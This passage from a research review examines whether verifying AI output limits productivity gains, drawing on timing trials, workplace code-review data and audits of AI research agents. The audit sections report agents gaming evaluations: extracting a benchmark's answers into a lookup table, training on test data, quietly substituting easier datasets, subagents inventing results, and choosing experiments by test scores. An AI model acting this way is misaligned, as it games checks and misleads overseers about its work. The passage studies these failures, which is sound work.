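Another critic of Leike's plan thinks people too readily accept informal arguments with hidden flaws, even when no AI is deceiving them. He points to philosophy and cryptography, where experts have trusted arguments and ciphers that later failed. Stating an argument formally is difficult and doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match the intended ones. Christiano grants that people make such mistakes but maintains that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is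 still easier than inventing it. Both can be right, because checking work can be easier than producing it even if the checkers are often wrong.

Leike thinks people probably can't reliably separate good alignment proposals from bad ones without help. He makes a weaker claim, that people with AI assistants will be better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. Experience with present systems can't fully test this claim. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike says that alignment researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models are not yet really superhuman.

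### Bought goods and contracted code

Flaws can also go unnoticed when nobody is trying to hide them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that if he researched an item in his house in depth, such as his desk or refrigerator, he would usually find flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes his neck sore hours later, and he may never connect the two. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research that people delegate to AI systems to have the same kind of flaws.

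A commenter who shares Christiano's view replies that Wentworth has conflated two claims. The first, "verification is easy", means that people notice most of the flaws that matter. The second, "verification is easier than generation", means only that checking takes less effort than doing the work. Unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator are evidence against the first claim, but they would be evidence against the second only if building a better refrigerator from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. Other commenters deny that Christiano ever believed the first claim.

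In GDPval, reviewing took about a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, yet trying GPT-5 first saved little time. Christiano's side can therefore be right that verification is easier than generation even if AI doesn't save much time.

Wentworth responds that a single important property can block delegation if it is hard to check. A buyer can easily tell whether a chair holds her weight, so she can easily get someone else to make one that does. The properties she can't check then become the main obstacle to getting what she wants. This resembles Amdahl's law, with the hard checks as the part that hasn't been sped up.

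Wentworth's example of contracted code is closer to research. A contractor delivers a large program, and the client wants to know whether it does what he wants and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle establish both, but Wentworth says that stating what the client wants in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the program, and that a security expert would still distrust the tool's assumptions.

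He also considers a biology paper claiming that a protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for invented data or for signs that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. But the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether the result is true. Finding out may require repeating the experiment, which could take as long as the original work.

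The size of the delegated piece also matters. One commenter, a programmer, says he gets lost when a colleague takes over the next step of something he is building, and would rather have written it himself. He can usually review a whole piece, delivered as a pull request, much faster than he could have built it. But unless he knows the plan for the whole project, he often can't tell from the pull request whether the feature was the right one to build. This suggests delegating complete pieces with a clear purpose, while the researcher decides which pieces the project needs.

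### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) starts from the same asymmetry but accepts that it varies from task to task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Wei says the same of some data-processing programs, because following someone else's code can take as long as writing your own. Other tasks take longer to check than to propose a solution for. Anyone can recommend eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is healthy would take years.

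Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five conditions, which the table applies to one task that meets most of them and to his diet example.

| Condition | Competition maths problem with an answer key | Whether a new diet improves health |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since they may value different outcomes |
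| Checking one solution takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with many more participants |
| The check tracks quality closely | Mostly, though bad reasoning can reach a right answer | No, since people differ and don't always follow the diet |
| The check can rank solutions by quality | No, an answer is right or wrong | Yes, by the size of the effect |

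The explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. With a fast and accurate checker, developers can make many adjustments, each based on good information. The maths example doesn't meet the fifth condition, but that is easy to fix, because averaging right and wrong answers over many problems gives a graded score. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and improves on the best. One problem suited to it is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one.

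As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them so far. He also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because researchers chose the popular benchmarks for being possible to score. Wentworth criticised the argument from NP in a similar way. AI systems have improved quickly on checkable tasks, but the benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The mechanism Wei describes is a better reason to accept the law.

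If the law holds, tasks with a low R will also tend to have a high w, because developers can train on them most effectively. Speedups would be very uneven, with large gains on easily checked tasks and small gains or losses elsewhere. On tasks that only human judgement can score, training rewards whatever looks right, even if it is wrong. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that this problem will be worst where the research resembles philosophy or forecasting.

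However, Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition problem, and a good set of tests saves a programmer much tedious reading. The preparation is worthwhile if it serves enough outputs. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours writing tests that cut the time to check each output from an hour to six minutes. She saves 54 minutes per output, so the tests save time overall from the twelfth output on. A project that needs only one analysis may never produce twelve outputs, unless an agent makes many attempts at it. AlphaEvolve is an extreme case, using one scoring program to check a huge number of candidate solutions to a single problem.

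Sometimes the preparation for checking is most of the work. The critic who mentioned cryptography gives the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guesses that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already spent learning what makes a cipher good, including which attacks to test it against. They still can't prove that AES is secure. Checking was the larger job if it includes that earlier effort, but if the effort counts as background knowledge, evaluating one more cipher takes comparatively little work. An AI system that produces ciphers would benefit from the field's existing knowledge, but a new field has to develop its methods of checking first.

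When a research question has no known answer to check against, researchers can partly make up for this by running the analysis code on simulated data with a known effect and seeing whether it recovers the effect. This can expose errors in the code, but it won't show whether the method suits the real data.

### What theory can settle

Mathematics settles part of the dispute by showing that a universal checker is impossible. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, including whether a script computes the quantity its author intended. This doesn't rule out checking a particular script. Whether P equals NP remains open, but a proof either way would not show how many hours a researcher needs to check one analysis, because the question concerns how the time needed to solve the hardest cases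 grows with input size.

Empirical evidence is needed to establish how R compares with H for a particular kind of research, how many errors remain after a check of a given length, and whether people can reliably confirm flaws that an assistant points out. Christiano suggests looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where ground truth is available. With software, for example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by carrying out the attack. Christiano looked at some entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

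Wentworth considers this weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice the cases that count against it. Leike's talk describes an experimental design that partly avoids this problem. The experimenter plants a flaw in a piece of work, randomly gives each reviewer the original or the flawed version, and records whether the reviewer finds the flaw. She then knows what the reviewers missed, at least among the flaws she planted.

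## Timing studies of people who code with AI

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves time, once checking is counted, is to time people at work. Researchers can randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI and stop timing only when the work is acceptable. The comparison then includes the time spent specifying the task, waiting for the AI, checking its output and fixing mistakes. Most studies of this kind have timed programmers, whose projects also keep records of who reviewed what.

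Some early trials found large speedups. In one, programmers with an AI assistant wrote a basic web server in 56% less time, or about 2.3 times as fast. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that the participants could see the automatic tests the server had to pass. Checking therefore took them almost no effort, and the strong form of the argument predicts a large gain in such cases. But the task was also small and probably resembled code the model had trained on, so easy checking may not be the reason for the speedup.

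### METR's trial with experienced developers

Becker and colleagues at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, chose a much harder setting. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each issue. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The recorded time included any changes the developer made after a colleague reviewed the pull request.

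Over 246 issues, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speedup of 0.84. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. The developers had some sense of which issues suited AI, since it didn't slow them down on the issues where they expected it to help most. But they misjudged its overall effect even after weeks of using it, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

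To see where the time went, the researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 recordings of issues where AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The time labelled as reviewing is too short to explain the whole slowdown. If an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and cleanup account for about 11 minutes, so even if they took no time, the issue would still take 108.

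But that label probably misses some of the checking, because testing and debugging had their own category. The developers also spent time on output they never used. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding the result and solving it by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all of them said they had to modify it.

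The developers' expertise is another likely cause. They knew the code so well that manual work was quick, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The AI also lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data. In the speedup formula, the manual time H was short and the chance w of a usable draft was low, so AI could have slowed these developers down even if checking had been fairly quick.

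The trial does not count the time colleagues spent reviewing the pull requests. It includes the time developers spent on repairs after review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, though the difference could be due to chance.

### What the average hides

Lijo re-analysed the trial's public data and reproduced the 19% slowdown. That figure compares geometric means, which give each issue's percentage change equal weight. Comparing average hours per issue, with the same adjustment for difficulty, gives a slowdown of 24%. This is higher mainly because times varied more with AI, and unusually long issues raise the ordinary average more than the geometric mean. The trial had only 16 developers, and under the statistical method Lijo prefers for small samples, the confidence interval around the 19% just includes zero.

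Neither average shows how often AI helped, because the developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it. Suppose three issues took 1, 2 and 3 hours with AI, and three similar ones took 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 hours without it. If the first three would have taken 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 hours without AI, in that order, AI slowed all of them. But if they would have taken 1.5, 2.5 and 0.5 hours, AI helped on the first two and slowed only the third. Applying this reasoning to the full data, Lijo finds that AI may have helped on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%.

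The strong form of the argument predicts gains on some tasks and losses on others. An average slowdown could occur even with large gains on the issues that were easiest to check. Testing the prediction would require many more issues, sorted before random assignment by how hard they are to check. Lijo estimates that a trial as noisy as this one would need about 1,350 issues to detect even an overall effect of 10%.

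### METR's follow-up in late 2025

The models in that trial are now several generations old. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no change in time.

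METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand, so the trial never recorded what may have been tenfold speedups. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

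METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. Better tools will make this kind of trial harder to run, since the people who gain most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and ones with fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding issues, but would be less realistic than having people work on their own projects.

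### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

The open-source projects in METR's first trial had strict reviewers, so a developer who submitted careless work could expect to spend time fixing it. Where nobody sends work back, people can save time by letting more errors through.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues showed this with consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used the model were 25% faster and did better work. The researchers also chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that they expected the model to do badly. Lijo gives the results for that task, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

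| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 min | 84.5% | 44.6 min |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 min | 70.6% | 43.8 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 min | 60.0% | 43.7 min |

Measured by time alone, the last group had a speedup of 1.44. But the three groups took almost exactly the same time per correct answer, and the groups with AI left more wrong answers for somebody else to find. Lijo calculates that for both AI groups, the saving would be cancelled if a wrong answer later took up about 48 minutes, not much longer than doing the task by hand. A client who acted on bad advice could easily lose more time than that.

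The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have reasonably judged that a wrong answer in an experiment would do too little harm to justify much checking. The published results fit both explanations. An experiment that varied the penalty for a wrong answer, or told participants how often the model failed, could help show which is right.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

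Workplace records cover far more people than the trials and follow them for longer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

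Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. Review also changed.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
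| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because it also had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewers coped mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. If comments are a rough sign of close attention, each reviewer gave close attention to no more pull requests than before, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading. The additional pull requests received lighter human review or only automated review.

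This is what we would expect from the weak form of the argument if human review can't be sped up. The company kept increasing its output past that limit by changing its standard of checking. Whether this change did any harm depends on how good the AI reviewers are. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, and no unusual number of bug fixes after AI-written changes. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but they can miss outages, defects that emerge slowly and code that is hard to maintain.

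Individual AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time may be mostly waiting, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent reading. The AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the comparison didn't capture.

The doubling has several possible causes. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, the models improved during the study, and everyone knew that management was counting pull requests. He and colleagues found few signs that developers were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if people were splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. To separate the effect of AI from company-wide trends, they compared each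 developer's change in output with that of colleagues in the same months. This gives their main estimate, a factor of 1.46 instead of 2.09. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much. Their estimates of the average gain after a developer adopted AI range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

### More code but few more releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* counts changes to code, much of which may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured projects and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, matched AI users with similar developers, and compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. Adding interactive agents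 brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But with all three, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

The paper's explanation is that software production depends on its weakest link. Its statistical measure of this is the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which describes how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low. In the standard formula with that elasticity, if AI and human effort start with equal weight, output is

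(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and H is now human effort, both relative to their starting levels. Raising A by 180% with H fixed raises output by 24%. Raising A without limit raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but with any weights an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output, much as Amdahl's law does.

Human effort in this calculation includes deciding what to build, combining changes, testing, reviewing and publishing, so we can't tell from the elasticity how much of the bottleneck is checking. If the figures describe the same developers, each release now has more than twice as many commits behind it. Some of that extra code may be held up in review. But agents may also commit more often than people do, releases may have become larger, or developers may be starting projects they never meant to publish.

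Lack of demand may also matter. Across four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Faster checking would help developers publish more apps, but it wouldn't give people more time to use them.

### What the AI laboratories report

The companies that build these models have the most experience of using them for AI research, but most of what they publish about it is self-reported. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes an internal study at Anthropic in which staff reported a large gain in productivity and merged pull requests per engineer rose. The review notes that such figures measure the volume of output, which is not strictly productivity. There is also reason to be cautious about what staff report, because the developers in METR's first trial wrongly thought AI had sped them up.

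In September 2026, Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. An intervention could be a one-line answer to an agent's question or an afternoon of debugging, so the figure can't be converted into time spent checking. It also excludes failed tasks. But if more than half of even the successful tasks needed help, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones will, someone has to be ready to step in on every task, which limits how many agents one researcher can usefully run.

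### Whether checking is the cause

METR assigned its tasks at random, so the slowdown in its first trial is good evidence of how access to AI affected those developers' time. It is much weaker evidence of why they slowed down, because METR did not vary how hard the work was to check. The screen recordings help, but they show only how long checking took, not how the developers would have worked if checking had been easier.

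Workplace records, by contrast, show how review changes over many months as the amount of AI-written code grows. But they usually can't separate the effects of AI from those of other changes, and they seldom record how carefully anyone read the code.

The 19% slowdown in the trial and the nearly 50% increase in pull requests at the company differ partly because they are measures of different things. A developer who runs three agents at once can finish more pull requests in a month even if each takes longer than it would by hand. The company's developers also had better tools and had had months to learn them. The age of the code may matter too. He and colleagues found a 44% gain in repositories created since 2022 but only a 12% gain in older ones, which could be due to chance. METR's developers worked on projects that were about ten years old on average. Old code may make AI output harder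 to check, because a change can break a distant part of the program, but it also makes good output harder to produce.

Studies of code review disagree about whether people are checking less. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agents' work was recovering. By early 2026, the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed had fallen from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the rate for human work, which stayed at about 14%. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review was declining over much the same period.

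Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result could be counted as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking her own. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than people's. Her reading adds to the time spent checking either way, but a colleague who didn't write the request may notice a misunderstanding that she shares with the agent.

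*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) has data closer to research, from more than 2,000 repositories of AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI, but the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. The rate was below 30% for contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. AI can't be the whole reason, because people reviewed only about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024, before the group had such tools.

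The evidence on effort and quality is just as mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. In contrast, He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds and no rise in the share of changes that were reversed. *Vibe Coding* summarises less favourable data from the analytics company Faros AI. Across 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. Faros sells tools for making such measurements, and its figures don't come from a controlled comparison. But Faros and He and colleagues could both be right about quality, because a count of reversed changes can miss problems such as incidents.

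A more direct test would vary how much work checking takes. Experimenters could let developers use AI on every task and give them ready-made tests for a randomly chosen half. If checking holds developers back, they should finish those tasks sooner, with no more errors in the final code. The AI agent must not have access to the tests, though, because running them would help it write better code, and the experiment could no longer separate the effect of easier checking from that of better drafts.

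## Audits of AI-written code and experiments

A timing study measures how long it takes until someone accepts the work, so it can't show which errors remain. Auditors look for those errors by reviewing finished code and papers, or by giving an AI system a task designed to expose particular mistakes.

### How a silent bug survives

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes one silent bug line by line. AIRA2 is a research agent from Meta, tested mainly on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The bug occurred in a competition to predict whether people had preferred the first of two chatbot answers, preferred the second or called a tie.

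An agent working on this competition measured its predictions by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that is certain and right every time gets 0, and one that always gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3 gets ln 3, or about 1.10.

The data had three columns, one for each outcome, and the agent wanted to convert each row to a single number, 0, 1 or 2. But the command it used returns the column's name instead of its position, so the labels became text such as "winner_model_b". A comment beside the line wrongly gives the result as 0, 1, 2. The agent then called a standard scoring function with 0, 1 and 2 as the expected labels. None of the text labels matched these numbers, so the function added no penalty for any row and returned a loss of 0.0 without warning. The model was unremarkable, but the search comparing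 candidate solutions kept it as the best because of this score.

The simplest check is to give the scoring function predictions whose correct score is already known. Hambardzumyan and colleagues do this with three cases, each given the same arbitrary prediction of 30%, 30% and 40%. The true outcomes had all received 30%, so the loss should have been −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, but the function returned 0.0. Printing the first few labels would also have exposed the bug, as would common sense, since no model predicts people's tastes perfectly. But an automated search ranks candidates only by their loss, so a loss of 0.0 would rank as the best possible result.

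Searching also makes such bugs more likely to survive, because it discards candidates whose bugs lower their scores and ranks highest those whose bugs raise them. If 1% of candidates contain a score-inflating bug, a search through 200 candidates has an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

### Taking the scoring out of the agent's hands

Earlier work, some of it by the same researchers, had found that agents' results on the final test got worse when the search ran longer. The proposed explanation was that the agents had overfitted, adapting their solutions to quirks of the data they used for scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected instead that the scores were unreliable. Each agent had split the data in its own way and reported its own result, so a candidate solution could win through a lucky split or a bug.

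Their remedy starts by dividing the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agents train their models on 80% of it, a separate program scores candidates on another 10% during the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final solution. Every candidate gets the same split, and the agents never see the labels in the two smaller parts. An agent submits its solution and receives only a score. The label bug could not have produced a winning score under this setup, because the agent no longer writes the code that computes the score.

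With the remedy, the agents placed on average at the 72nd percentile of the competition leaderboards after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. Without it, they stayed at about the 57th. (The paper's text puts the gains at 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than the 15.0 and 19.7 in its table of results.)

Test results kept improving when the final solution was chosen by its score during the search, and choosing by the untouched 10% instead made little difference. If the agents had been overfitting to the data used for scoring during the search, the test results should have kept getting worse. This is good evidence that noisy scoring caused the earlier decline, at least in searches of this length. The comparison removed the fixed splits, hidden labels and outside scoring all at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

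The remedy also reduces the work of checking. Once someone has prepared the splits for a task, the program can score any number of candidates without human help, as with the answer key in Wei's account of preparing checks in advance. But the remedy only works for tasks with known answers to hide.

### A controlled audit of two AI scientists

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audits two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can carry a research task through to a written paper. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, which is accepted if it satisfies a hidden rule, such as containing exactly three triangles and having a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns to classify the sequences.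 Luo and colleagues looked for four failures: choosing convenient benchmarks, training on test data, reporting only the more flattering measure, and using test results to decide which experiment to report.

Luo and colleagues asked Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 to each pick four datasets from a list of 20. The datasets were of increasing difficulty and had meaningless names, but the list included the best previous result on each. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. That share fell to 18% when Luo and colleagues removed the previous results, which had revealed which datasets were easy.

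To detect training on test data, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A method that hasn't seen the test labels can't then be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively, so a much higher score would suggest that it had. Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory had seen them. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more in four of its 20 runs, because it had replaced the data with an easier set of its own or used only part of the data. Luo and colleagues found such changes in five of its runs and in two of Agent Laboratory's 20, and the finished papers did not always mention them. The flipped labels made the highest scores look impossible, whereas a reader might otherwise have taken 97% for a success.

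The audit found no sign that either system reported only the more flattering of two equally valid measures. The systems' choice often depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes reported a measure that nobody had asked for.

The last test gave each system's selection step five finished experiments, ranked by how well they had done on the training and validation data. Luo and colleagues then reversed only the test scores, so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score. Both systems' choices changed, which shows that test scores influenced them. Agent Laboratory chose the top-ranked experiment in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. The AI Scientist v2's rate fell from 82% to 31.5%, and it chose the bottom-ranked experiment in 49% of trials, having never chosen it before.

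Choosing the method with the highest test score inflates the reported result even if every experiment is sound. Suppose 20 methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each is tested on 1,000 items. Their scores will vary by chance, and if their errors are independent, the highest will be about 72.7% on average. The winning method's code contains no error, and the inflation disappears only when someone tests the method on new data.

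Luo and colleagues ran both systems in 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, an OpenAI model that is now several generations behind. The rates may not hold for current agents. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix the selection bias, though, because the bias comes from showing test results to the selection step.

In a newer audit, from March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues examined AIRA2 agents running on Gemini 3 models. AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11 of 20 machine-learning tasks from recent research. The researchers then read all the solution code and found problems in five of the 11. In the worst case, the agent had downloaded a public copy of the benchmark, extracted the answers and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score where the previous record was 0.78. On another task, it trained on data that turned out to be the test set. On the other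 three, it used models that had probably been trained on the benchmark or were already nearly ready for the task. Hiding the labels from the agents did not help when the answers were on the internet.

### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

These failures all involve scores, whereas a change to ordinary software passes or fails tests, which may leave out things that matter to the project's maintainers. METR (2026) measured how often this happens in a study separate from its timing trials. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects, in which an AI system's change, or patch, counts as solving an issue if it passes automated tests.

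Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treated the patches much like ordinary pull requests and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict and inconsistent reviewing.

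Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automated tests. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the issue.

The models had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human contributors usually revise their work after review, so the result does not show that half of the patches were useless. METR expects better instructions could remove many of the faults. But not all of the patches were nearly finished. METR also tried counting a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The models' scores were again about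 half of what the tests had indicated.

The patches were also short. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, while those in an earlier METR comparison of 18 tasks and one model changed more than 500. Bad style is acceptable in a research script that nobody will maintain, so for research, the patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem are more worrying.

If we used a benchmark score as w, the chance that a draft is good enough, we would therefore overestimate the time that AI saves. Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI notes that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change. In a small METR sample of failed patches covering 27 issues, maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue.

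Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for security holes that tests miss. They gave coding tasks to seven agent systems and confirmed that in 170 of 1,030 runs the code passed the functional checks but was insecure. In one case, the agent had to repair a program that built a command from a user's input and ran it, which lets attackers run commands of their own. The agent limited the input's length but still ran commands built from it, and the code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and the tasks were all about security, so the rate of one in six is weak evidence about current agents or research code. But errors can escape other tests in the same way, because a test only tries the inputs that somebody thought of.

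### Working code and rejected papers

Code can work as intended and still fail to answer the research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asking the original researchers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data fall outside what a certain kind of model designed for tables can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credit for experiments.

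The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault people had to fix was in the software that ran the agents. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 people who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the agents had selected much of the data by hand or generated it artificially, with little justification. In the second paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Its reviewer called this a huge leap and thought the paper added little to existing work. Both reviewers found the writing so dense that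 it was hard to tell what mattered.

None of these faults is a silent bug. The agents supplied code to reproduce every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Five times, a subagent, which does part of the work for the main agent, invented or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to check its subagents and caught all five cases. These agents reported their work more honestly than those in the AIRA2 audit, perhaps because they had to write a paper rather than maximise a score, though two papers are too few to be sure.

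The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the researchers. One reviewer pointed out that failing with six hand-designed statistics does not prove that nothing would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. We can't tell whether the reviewers were good judges of research, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

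The original researchers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some members of the core team disclose that they already doubted that AI would soon improve itself out of control. Nobody gave a person the same six days for comparison. But a second run on the question about tables, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, had much the same faults, although it did test its ideas on real data that had shifted, which the first agent had mostly avoided.

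Grading one such paper properly takes days and an expert on that exact question, so the study covers only two. The strong form of the argument implies this for open-ended research, where work is quick to produce and slow to judge. The study did not test a more modest arrangement, in which a researcher designs the experiments herself and leaves the engineering to the agent. She would then have fewer of the agent's decisions to judge, and she would be making the design decisions, which the agents handled worst.

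### How reliable is human research code?

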